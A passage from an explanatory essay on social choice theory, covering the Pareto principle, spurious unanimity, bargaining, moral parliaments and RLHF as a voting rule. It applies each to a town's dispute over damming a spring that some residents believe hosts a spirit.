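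The advisers could also leave desert aside and agree only on sentences. This works for the burglar, and none of them has to give up a view about free will. The survey of 20 countries gives some reason to expect such agreement to be common, since people's answers about punishment varied less between the two stories than their answers about control. But Hannikainen and colleagues asked how much punishment a killer deserved and did not offer confinement without blame as an alternative, so we can infer little from the result about how many people would accept Sam's policy. The advisers have no sentence in common for the poisoner, so they would have to reach a compromise by voting or bargaining.

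The advisers also agree less about the burglar than it appears from the table. Leo and Cora think the burglar deserves four years, while Sam expects the danger to last that long. If treatment works within a year, Sam will want to release the burglar, and the others will object that three years remain. If the burglar is still dangerous after four years, Sam may want to extend the confinement, and Leo and Cora will say that the punishment is complete. They may also disagree about prison conditions, which Sam thinks should be no worse than safety requires. To agree on the sentence, the advisers would have to settle the release rule and the conditions as well as the number of years.

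## Unanimous preferences that rest on incompatible beliefs

Leo, Cora and Sam all want the burglar confined for four years, each for a different reason. An institution might act on their agreement without asking about the reasons. Under the *Pareto principle*, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. A strong version adds that if some people prefer an option and nobody prefers the other, the group should side with them. The Pareto principle can lead to bad conclusions when people's beliefs differ, although it is appealing in such cases because it requires no translation between world models and no probability for Ana's spirit.

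### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used the principle to derive a formula for combining values. Suppose people are choosing between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. Each person $i$ ranks the lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function $u_i$ over the outcomes, and the group does the same with a function $u_0$. If the group also obeys the Pareto principle, then

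$$u_0 = b + \sum_i a_i u_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and no weight $a_i$ is negative. The group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, nobody prefers either, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's value for a lottery can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin to decide between two lotteries averages each member's expected utilities for them. It also averages the group's values, because the group uses expected utility as well. The group's value must then be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form always turn averages into averages.

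The theorem doesn't fix the weights. As Mongin and Pivato (2019) point out in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, it also assumes that everyone faces the same lotteries. People may want different things, but they must agree on how likely each outcome is, and each must have a utility for every outcome on a shared list.

### Groups whose members disagree about probabilities

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, dropped the assumption of shared probabilities. They looked for a procedure that forms the group's beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone, then picks the option with the highest expected utility. They required the procedure to respect unanimous beliefs and never choose an option when everyone preferred another. They proved that any such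 procedure must take the group's beliefs from a single person.

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) found a similar conflict for groups that satisfy L. J. Savage's theory of rational choice, in which a person's preferences reveal both their probabilities and their utilities. Under weak versions of the Pareto principle, and some technical conditions, the only possible rules are dictatorial, meaning that the group copies one member in everything. Under the strong version, no rule is possible. Suppose two people differ in both probabilities and utilities. If one of them is the dictator, the group never contradicts a unanimous preference. But sometimes the dictator is indifferent while the other person has a preference, and the strong principle then requires the group to side with the other person instead of copying the dictator.

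One way to avoid the conflict is to let utilities depend on the state of the world as well as on the outcome, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that a group with complete freedom to do this can add up its members' expected utilities and satisfy every version of the principle. But nothing then determines the group's beliefs. For example, a 25% chance of losing 8 points and a 50% chance of losing 4 have the same effect on every choice, so we can't tell from the group's choices which chance it believes in.

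Adding own-model scores does much the same thing. The total includes Ana's 0 for the dam without the group having to judge how likely the spirit is to exist. Mongin thinks this gives up too much, because a Bayesian group should have beliefs. A town that would rather not decide whether spirits exist might see it as an advantage. Adding own-model scores causes trouble in other cases, where people's beliefs contradict each other.

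### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either may back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-5) = 0.10$$

from fighting, which is better than 0. Both therefore prefer the duel, and the Pareto principle tells society to prefer it too. Adding own-model scores gives the same answer, by 0.20 to 0. Yet whoever wins, the two utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4.

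The gentlemen can't both be right about their chances. If they agreed on a probability $p$ that the first would win, the first would expect $6p - 5$ from the duel and the second $1 - 6p$. These add up to −4, so at least one gentleman would refuse to fight.

Gilboa and colleagues call this *spurious unanimity*, a term they take from Mongin. The gentlemen disagree about who should win and about who will win, but both favor the duel because each expects the winner he wants. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't use this agreement to justify the duel, but they don't argue that society should stop it.

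### Mongin's argument about reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives a general argument that such agreements have no force. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it circulated for years before publication. It concerns an observer who has to judge on society's behalf, and it has three premises:

1. The observer must have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
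2. People's preferences between the options are not such a reason in themselves.
3. The observer may draw reasons only from people's preferences and from their reasons for those preferences.

The second and third premises imply that the observer has to rely on people's own reasons. If those reasons conflict, the third premise leaves the observer no way to choose between them. The agreement therefore doesn't oblige the observer to share the preference or to take the opposite view.

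Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The others want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a few more visitors and a little more convenience. Everyone supports the bridge, but whichever group is wrong about its effects would oppose it if it learned the truth.

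In a second version, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics welcome the first effect but regret the second, because they think better-off people will demand more say in politics. The sentimentalists regret the first effect and welcome the second. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Correcting people's beliefs would not expose this disagreement, because none of their beliefs are false.

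The first premise is hard to reject, since an observer with no reason for a judgement could hardly recommend it to others. The third describes the Pareto principle's purpose, which is to build social judgements out of individual ones. An AI with its own evidence about who shoots better would reject the third premise, but it would then be relying on that evidence rather than on the gentlemen's agreement.

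The second premise is the most open to dispute. Mongin defends it with cases such as a smoker who prefers to go on smoking although stopping would be better for them. Such a preference doesn't settle what is good for one person, and that doesn't change if everybody shares it. Many people would still say that a community may do what all its members want because the decision is theirs. Mongin treats this as a separate principle of democratic sovereignty, which makes a unanimous decision legitimate without showing that the option is better. Defenders of *incompletely theorised agreements*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why, would go further and say that such agreement is often all a society needs. Even if an AI has permission to carry out a unanimous request, that doesn't entitle it to infer that the requested option is best.

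### Keeping part of the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues apply the principle only where people's beliefs agree. They call an option a lottery if everyone assigns the same probability to each of its outcomes. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, if everyone is indifferent between two such lotteries, society must be indifferent too. The duel isn't such a lottery, so the condition doesn't apply.

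Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) require society to share a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that determine the outcomes. They prove that, if society and every individual maximise expected utility, this condition holds if and only if society's utility is a linear combination of individual utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of individual probabilities. Brandl (2021) obtained a similar result for relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them.

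Surprisingly, a condition on preferences also determines how to combine beliefs. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one half. Then everyone is indifferent between receiving outcome $x$ if it happens and $y$ if it doesn't, and receiving the reverse. The condition requires society to be indifferent too, so unless society values $x$ and $y$ equally, it must also give the event a probability of one half. Extending this argument to other events leads to linear pooling, the rule that set the probability of Ana's spirit at 1/3.

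But people sometimes agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has. Mongin and Pivato imagine a card drawn from a deck with a single Joker. Alice and Bob can bet together either that it is an ordinary card or that it is the Joker. Alice privately learns that it isn't black, and Bob that it isn't red. Both now give an ordinary card a probability of 96% and prefer to bet that the card is ordinary. The restricted condition requires society to share their preference, although their information together proves that the card is the Joker. Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*.

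*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that a group that also updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule has to combine its members' beliefs geometrically, multiplying their probabilities instead of adding them. This works for the cards, because Alice rules out black, Bob rules out red, and only the Joker is left. But like the formula for the jurors' evidence, it can't handle people who are certain of opposite things, as Ana and Chen may be about the spirit.

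Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, think that a theorem about society's values shouldn't also dictate its beliefs. They use events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, however different their opinions are. For example, people may disagree strongly about how fast a river will flow tomorrow. But if their probabilities are spread smoothly, they will nearly agree that the tenth decimal digit of the measurement is as likely to be odd as even, and they will agree even more closely about later digits. Private information about the river hardly changes the probabilities for the tenth digit, so complementary ignorance is much less of a problem.

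Pivato and Tchouante prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a Pareto principle limited to prospects of this kind makes society's utility a weighted sum and puts no constraint on its beliefs. A separate principle covers choices that involve only two outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. It keeps society's beliefs within the range of individual beliefs and doesn't constrain its values. The separation makes sense, but the town still needs some other way to find a probability for the spirit, which the merged world model couldn't provide. Distrusting everyone's beliefs doesn't help either. In *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), a planner who worries that people's beliefs are distorted ends up adopting one person's belief instead of combining them.

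Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that getting everyone in a town to accept the same range of probabilities isn't enough to avoid the problem if the town also has to respect people's refusals to judge. Under their principle, if nobody considers one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, which is worth 0 to both, with a reform. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the probability of the first state is between 20% and 80%, and they judge one policy at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high at every probability in that range. Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform at 80%, and Bob expects the same at 20%. So neither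 judges the status quo at least as good as the reform, and by the principle society can't either. But the reform gives them a total of −40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are diverse, society can follow this principle and count several people's tastes only if those people share a single probability for each state, not a range.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the principle to people who agree on probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes, so each person has a set of possible utility functions. For any choice of one function from each person's set, society must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the chosen functions. This would suit Ana, who may not know whether her value would end, move or settle on the practice of care if there were no spirit, because the town would have to take all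 three possibilities into account. But every function in the sets has to rate the same list of outcomes.

### When people's outcomes differ

The theorems of Harsanyi, Mongin, Gilboa and colleagues, Pivato and Tchouante, and Kurata and Nakamura all use one list of outcomes for everybody, and those that deal with differing beliefs also use one set of states of the world. Ana has a utility for "the spirit is angered", but Chen's world model doesn't contain that outcome, so Chen has no utility for the theorems to combine with hers. The dam also isn't a lottery in Gilboa and colleagues' sense, because Ana and Chen assign different probabilities to what happens in the spring.

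Everyone in the town agrees on the chances in a coin toss between the options, so Harsanyi's theorem applies if the town treats the dam, the weir and no works as the outcomes, ignores what each would lead to, and uses the own-model scores as utilities. The theorem then makes the group's score a weighted sum of own-model scores. But the same argument would recommend the duel if "duel" and "no duel" were the outcomes, with utilities of 0.10 and 0 for each gentleman, so it is doubtful as the justification that adding scores has lacked so far. Treating an option as an outcome puts people's beliefs inside their utilities, which hides any conflict between those beliefs. Mongin mentions a related objection by John Broome and others to economists who trust the Pareto principle once uncertainty is over: no outcome is ever final. Even after the weir is finished, Ana still has to wonder whether the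 spirit has gone, though Chen considers the matter settled.

The Pareto principle can still be useful here if the agreement doesn't depend on whose beliefs are right. The three residents don't all agree on the order of any two of the town's three options, but they all prefer the weir to a coin toss between the dam and no works. Their own-model scores for the weir are 8, 9 and 8, and the toss is worth 5 to each. They share this preference at every probability $p$ for the spirit and the souls, because the toss is always worth $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 10(1-p) + \frac{1}{2} \cdot 10p = 5$ to Ana and Ben, and the weir never falls below 8. If the group respects this preference and uses expected utility, it can't rank the weir last.

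Mongin and Pivato describe a 2016 theorem by Billot and Vergopoulos that does allow people to have different variables. Each person has a separate set of states and outcomes, and society has all the combinations. Under certain Pareto conditions, society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probability for a combination of states is the product of the individual probabilities. Since each person's utility depends only on that person's own states, society's score for an option equals the weighted sum of the scores people give it under their own models.

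The result assumes that people face independent risks, as when an insurer covers unrelated houses. But Ana, Ben and Chen all depend on the same river. If each is unsure how high it will rise, multiplying their probabilities treats it as three separate rivers, and gives some probability to a world in which Ana's spring is under water and Chen's is dry.

### A fence around the spring

Suppose all three residents support a proposal to fence off the spring. Ana wants to keep cattle and walkers away from the spirit, Ben wants nobody to disturb the dead, and Chen wants to stop the cattle from contaminating the water. By Mongin's definition, this agreement is spurious, because genuine unanimity requires shared reasons as well as a shared preference.

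However, his argument against spurious agreements doesn't work here. It depends on the reasons conflicting, so that the observer has to choose between them. Ana, Ben and Chen have different reasons, but they all favour the fence, so the observer needn't choose. In the second bridge example, the cynics regret what the sentimentalists want, whereas Chen has nothing against an undisturbed spirit.

Some invented numbers show how the fence differs from the duel. Suppose clean water is worth 3 points to anyone who cares only about the water, and the fence is worth 6 to Ana if the spirit exists and 5 to Ben if the souls do. The table gives each person's expected gain if everyone accepted the same probability $p$. In the duel, $p$ is the chance that the first gentleman wins. For the fence, $p$ is both the chance that the spirit exists and the chance that the souls do.

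| Expected gain | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel: first gentleman | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| Duel: second gentleman | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Fence: Ana | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Fence: Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fence: Chen | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two gentlemen would not both want the duel under any shared probability, but all three residents would want the fence whatever shared probability $p$ they gave to the spirit's existence. Each resident's expected gain from the fence is linear in $p$, so it is enough to check $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, and nobody has to decide how likely the spirit is.

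Economists have proposed conditions of this kind. Mongin and Pivato review a 2014 condition, *No-Betting Pareto*, which counts one option as better only if at least one probability distribution makes it at least as good for everybody. A stricter condition by Alon and Gayer requires each person, using their own beliefs, to expect everybody to gain. The fence meets both conditions and the duel meets neither. The first gentleman is 85% sure of winning, so by his own beliefs the duel is worth 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × (−5) = −4.1 to his opponent. He is relying on his opponent being mistaken, whereas Ana thinks Chen is right to want clean water.

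The agreement about the fence would be spurious in the harmful sense if Chen and Ana had other reasons for supporting it. Chen might expect people to forget a spring they can't visit, and hope that the town will then be able to build the dam. Ana might expect the fence to make the place more revered, and hope that nobody will ever dare to flood it. Both would still vote for the fence, but one of them would be wrong about its effects and would regret the vote, as in Mongin's first bridge example.

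Chen's reason also depends on a fact that the town can test. If the cattle don't contaminate the water, Chen gains nothing from the fence and may not want to pay for it, so the town should test the water before it treats the agreement as settled. It can't test for the spirit, but in this case it doesn't need to.

Even then, the three have agreed only to the fence. Chen would be happy with a gate for people, since only the cattle matter to Chen, while Ben may want no gate and Ana may want one for her offerings. If the town later filters its water, Chen will no longer need the fence and may ask the town to take it down. Ana and Ben will object, much as Sam and the other two advisers would disagree about the burglar's release.

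## Voting and bargaining over actions

Ana, Ben and Chen agree about the fence but disagree about whether to build the dam, the weir or nothing, so the town needs a rule for making that choice. The rule does not need to settle which hidden variables exist if it combines only the residents' rankings of the options, or the scores each resident gives the options under their own model.

One such rule adds up the scores that people give the options using their own models, but the totals depend on the scale each person uses. If Ana scored the options 0, 80 and 100 instead of 0, 8 and 10, the totals would be 10, 97 and 110, and the "no works" option would win. Voting and some forms of bargaining don't have this problem.

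### Bargaining from a fallback

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for people who can all gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements. It starts from the *fallback*, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Let $d_i$ be person $i$'s own-model score for the fallback. Among the options that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, the solution picks the one with the largest product of gains:

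$$\prod_i \bigl(S_i(a) - d_i\bigr).$$

If Ana multiplies all her scores by ten, every product grows tenfold, so the same option wins. The product is also higher when the same total gain is split evenly, since gains of 2 and 2 multiply to 4, while gains of 3 and 1 multiply to 3.

Suppose the town will pick one of the three options at random if the residents fail to agree. Each person then values this fallback at the average of their scores for the three options.

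| | Fallback | Gain from dam | Gain from weir | Gain from no works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | −6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 6.33 | −6.33 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Chen | 6 | 4 | 2 | −6 |

The weir is the only option that gives everyone a gain, so it wins.

If the fallback is no works, Ana and Ben already have their best outcome. The weir would lower Ana's score by 2 points and Ben's by 1, so they refuse it, and Chen gets no water. If the fallback is the dam, Chen refuses everything else, and the town floods the spring. The fallback therefore matters as much here as the probability of the spirit did in the merged world model. But the residents can discuss the fallback more easily in public, because whether the council may build without everyone's consent is a legal question they can argue about without mentioning spirits.

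An unfavourable fallback doesn't always end the bargaining. If the fallback is to build nothing, Chen would gain 8 points from the weir and could offer the others something in return, such as control of the land around the spring. If that were worth more than 2 points to Ana and more than 1 to Ben, all three would gain. But Ana might refuse because she believes the spirit's home is not hers to sell.

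### Majorities that contradict each other

Voting needs no fallback, but majority verdicts may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the residents agree that the town should reject the dam if it would drive out a spirit or make souls suffer, and otherwise build it. Ana doesn't believe in the souls, and Ben doesn't believe in the spirit.

| | The dam would drive out a spirit | The dam would make souls suffer | The town should reject the dam |
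|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each resident's views are consistent, but a majority rejects each of the two reasons for opposing the dam, and a majority still opposes it. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*. Lawyers knew it as the doctrinal paradox, in which a panel of judges can find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, yet also find by majority that the defendant is not liable. The essay *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* makes the same point about panels of experts.

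List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge two separate claims and a third that depends on both. No rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, count all members equally, treat all claims the same way, and always return a consistent set of group judgments.

The town can avoid this conflict by voting only on the reasons, which approves the dam, or only on the dam, which rejects it. Voting on the reasons has the same effect as removing the spirit and the souls from the calculation. Ben votes against Ana's reason and Ana votes against Ben's, so both objections fail even though both people oppose the dam. Voting on the dam seems fairer to them, but it leaves the town with no reasons to apply to its next decision.

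Suppose the graves lie a little higher than the spring. An engineer proposes a low dam that would flood the spring but not the graves, and Ben and Chen vote for it. A year later the engineer proposes raising the dam, which would flood the graves. Ana believes that the spirit has already gone, so she and Chen vote for it. The town has built in two steps the dam that it would have rejected by two votes to one if it had been proposed all at once.

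### Moral parliaments

Ben could have prevented this by promising to vote against the low dam if Ana voted against raising it. Philosophers have studied such deals in a different setting, where one person is unsure which moral theory is true. Moral theories also disagree about what there is to value, and it is hard to compare a wrong in one with a loss in another. Bostrom (2009) informally suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability.

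Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, used a version of Nash's bargaining formula instead of voting. It raises each theory's gain over a fallback outcome to the power of the theory's probability, then picks the option with the largest product. Moral theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Possible fallbacks include the worst outcome for each theory, doing nothing, and a *random dictator*, which follows the favourite option of a theory chosen at random. In a town, the fallback is easier to identify because laws usually determine what happens when talks fail.

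Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that the result depends on how one divides up the decisions. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal probability to two theories, which score the four combinations as follows.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
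| Help homeless people | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices separately, the formula has her toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she takes them together, it selects the combination worth 9 under both, which follows each theory on the choice where it assigns higher stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on grouping against the approach, because nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once. They also object that the formula rates tossing a coin for an entire charity budget as highly as splitting it between two causes. They tentatively prefer a weighted sum of the theories' scores, put on a common scale by *normalisation*.

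In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) have delegates negotiate and then vote. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. On that belief, even a small party can affect the result, so a majority has a reason to offer it a compromise.

This rule works well in the spring example. If the residents voted for their favourites, "no works" would have a two-thirds chance and the dam one third. Ana and Ben would each expect 6.67 points and Chen 3.33. The weir is worth 8 points to Ana, 9 to Ben and 8 to Chen, so all three would do better by agreeing to vote for it. Under an ordinary majority vote, Ana and Ben would have chosen "no works".

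Newberry and Ord don't want an option that almost everyone rejects to win by luck, so in their method the option with the most votes wins, but the imaginary delegates believe that a lottery will decide. Real residents would know the actual rule. Ana and Ben would know that they had a majority and would have no reason to compromise, so to get them to compromise, a town would have to be willing to hold the lottery.

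Newberry and Ord concede that the parliament's choices between pairs of options can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Bundling more decisions together reduces this problem but makes it harder to work out what the parliament would decide.

### Weights that follow predictions

An AI that serves several people usually makes a series of decisions and learns between one decision and the next. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what policy two people with different beliefs should choose for a machine they own together. Their models share only the machine's possible actions and observations. Each person has their own set of hidden states, so one owner can believe in spirits while the other does not.

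A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for both owners, each judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that such a policy must weight each owner's expected utility by how well that owner predicted what the machine has seen. If $a$ stands for the machine's actions so far, $o$ for its observations and $b$ for its next action, it chooses $b$ to maximise

$$w_1 P_1(o \mid a)\, E_1[U_1 \mid o, a, b] + w_2 P_2(o \mid a)\, E_2[U_2 \mid o, a, b],$$

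where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are starting weights.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy. With equal starting weights, the formula produces this policy. After the robot sees red, giving Alice the cake scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. No fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities could produce this policy.

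Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that served two owners with different beliefs. It moved across a grid that the first owner thought was firm ground and the second thought was ice, on which one move in five goes astray. Each owner wanted it to reach a different goal. The agent first headed for the second owner's goal, but after eight moves without a slip it turned towards the first owner's. The second owner would expect a run like that only about 17% of the time, so the odds had shifted about sixfold in the first owner's favour. When the researchers put the agent on ice instead, it slipped on its first move, and the first owner's weight immediately fell to zero.

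Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing owner's expected gain as the agent went along. The second owner's expected gain fell sharply after the agent turned, and the researchers acknowledge that a losing party may then want to end the cooperation.

The machine in effect settles a bet between Alice and Bob. Their agreement is a case of spurious unanimity, because each relies on the other being wrong about the camera. Critch's theorem describes what two negotiators would agree to, which may differ from what an impartial observer would recommend.

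Critch does not discuss spirits, but his formula applies to them. If two people give the same probabilities to everything the machine could observe, then $P_1(o \mid a) = P_2(o \mid a)$ and their relative weights never change. Ana and Chen are in this position if the spirit's departure leaves no trace. The machine would keep maximising the same weighted sum of their own-model scores, however long it watched the spring. This justifies adding scores better than Harsanyi's theorem did, because it allows people's hidden variables to differ. It depends on accepting that the town may act on what people would sign.

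The weights do change if Ana expects something that Chen doesn't. Suppose again that Ana puts the chance of an illness within a year of the spirit's departure at 60%, and Chen puts it at 5%. The town builds the dam, which Ana is sure will drive the spirit out. If they began with equal weights and an illness follows, Ana's share of the total rises to 92%. If no illness follows, it falls to 30%. The new weights apply to everything the machine decides, so Ana could lose influence over the school budget because of a prediction about illness. Ben can't lose influence this way because his belief about souls makes no testable predictions, so the rule would reward people for keeping their beliefs untestable.

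The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that ignored one owner completely would still be Pareto optimal, and Critch notes that the result doesn't account for what each owner could get without the other. The owners would need something like Nash's bargaining solution to choose the weights. Critch assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and that they still disagree, and warns that people might misstate their beliefs or exaggerate their alternatives.

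### Preference training as a vote

AI developers already combine people's preferences without asking for their reasons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which tends to give the preferred answers higher scores, and then train the AI to produce answers that score highly.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people disagree, the standard way of fitting these scores ranks answers by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer. This is equivalent to an old voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score.

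In the spring example, building nothing gets 4 points, the weir 3 and the dam 2. This result doesn't depend on the residents' reasons or the strength of their preferences. Ana would rank the options in the same order whether the weir was worth 1 or 9 to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the highest average utility. In their illustration, a chatbot for students learns to say little about a grant for poor families, because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other content.

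Voters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If Chen claimed to like the weir more than the dam, the weir would have 4 points and tie with no works. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that many developers first replace disagreement with the majority's choice for each pair of options. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win, and no works again comes first.

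The list of options can also decide the result. Suppose the engineer adds three more dam designs, and everybody ranks each one just below the previous one. The original dam now gets 11 points, no works 10 and the weir 9, so the dam wins although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues regard such near-duplicates as a serious problem for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways.

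One response is to record the disagreement, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did by training reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. Raters had made some of the training comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that judged answers by the low end of their range did so on 13%, and was about as good at recognising helpful answers. Such a model might detect that people are divided about the dam, but it would not identify spirits as the reason.

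Other researchers have changed the voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several alternatives, some still tentative. *Nash learning* trains the AI to produce a mixture of answers that no rival answer would beat in a vote on average. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash bargaining, and the method is closely related to a 1984 voting method called *maximal lotteries*. It would choose the "no works" option, which beats both others by two votes to one. *MaxMin-RLHF* aims to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. It would choose the weir, whose lowest score is 8, but only if the town could compare the residents' scores.

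*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training objective of this kind contains a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers chose one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that standard training can give minorities too little weight, and proposes describing models by their effects so that designers can specify other social goals. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies how to make training satisfy formal conditions on voting when some answers are more alike than others.

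These proposals improve how votes are counted, but an AI also has to act in cases nobody voted on. Halpern and colleagues note that the learned preferences must extend to new answers, new prompts and new users. The reward model extends them using whatever variables it has learned. If Ana has voted against a dam and a canal, it might generalise as if she disliked concrete. So although people can vote on listed actions without sharing an ontology, the AI introduces one when it generalises from their votes.

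### Agreement without shared reasons

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended incompletely theorised agreements, in which people settle a particular case and leave the deeper theory open, as judges constantly do. He argued that they let people with different fundamental commitments live together and show each other respect, since nobody has to lose an argument about what matters most. They also leave room to change course later. The drawback is inconsistency between cases, as in the example of the dam built in two stages.

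The philosopher Jacques Maritain told of a UNESCO discussion in the late 1940s at which someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights. They replied that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, names neither God nor nature as the source of its rights. It has lasted, but governments have disputed ever since what several of those rights require, as one would expect when people accept them for different reasons.

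John Rawls wanted a more stable kind of agreement, an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies all endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a truce that lasts only while the balance of power does, such as the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. The agreement on the fence is closer to a truce, because Chen would drop it as soon as the town could filter its water. It would be closer to an overlapping consensus if Chen also thought that towns should leave their residents' sacred places alone where they can.

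Theorists of *public reason* ask what justifies laws to the people who must obey them. On *consensus* accounts, the justification must use reasons that all citizens can share, so Ana's belief in the spirit can't count. On *convergence* accounts, which Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier have defended, each citizen needs a sufficient reason of their own, which can be religious. Ana's objection then counts, and may be enough to defeat the dam.

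The convergence view seems right that Ana shouldn't have to restate her objection in Chen's terms before the town listens. But if every resident has a veto, the result depends on what happens after a veto, and convergence theorists generally assume that the state then does not act. In the spring example, the works would not go ahead, and Chen could reasonably ask why going without water should count as neutral.

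### Misjudged actions and uneven lists

People can score a dam, but they may be unable to score a long plan by an advanced AI, just as Wentworth's farmer had no way to think about genetic engineering. An AI could predict how Ana would judge a plan if she understood it. To do so, it must estimate how the plan would affect the spirit she believes in, but her beliefs may not determine the effect of, say, seeding clouds above the valley. The more the AI has to fill in, the less the score reflects her own judgment.

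The list of actions can also affect the result. Ana and the engineer may disagree about whether asking the spirit's permission makes a weir a different option. Adding dam designs changed the winner under Borda count, and it affects bargaining too. With four dams on the list, each worth 10 to Chen, a fallback of choosing from the list at random is worth 8 to Chen, so Chen gains nothing from agreeing to the weir. Letting any resident add an option and merging options that nobody distinguishes would help, but people may disagree about which differences are real.

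Finally, factual mistakes change the scores. Suppose Ana wrongly believes that a weir would also poison the wells, and so scores it 2 instead of 8. The weir's total falls to 19, and the option of no works wins with 20. Under bargaining with a random fallback, her fallback is now worth 4, so she rejects the weir. The town then draws lots, so because of her mistake she faces a one-in-three risk of the dam, her worst outcome.

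The town can correct that error without disputing her belief in the spirit. It could have the engineer test how weirs affect wells, show everyone the results, and only then ask for scores. Ana, Ben and Chen can all check a well. If Ana still scores the weir at 2, the town will have to decide whether to use her score as it stands.

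## Comparing how strongly people care

Adding own-model scores makes sense only if a point is worth the same to everyone. Scores of 0, 80 and 100 describe the same preferences as 0, 8 and 10, yet multiplying Ana's scores by any factor above 3.5 makes "no works" win.

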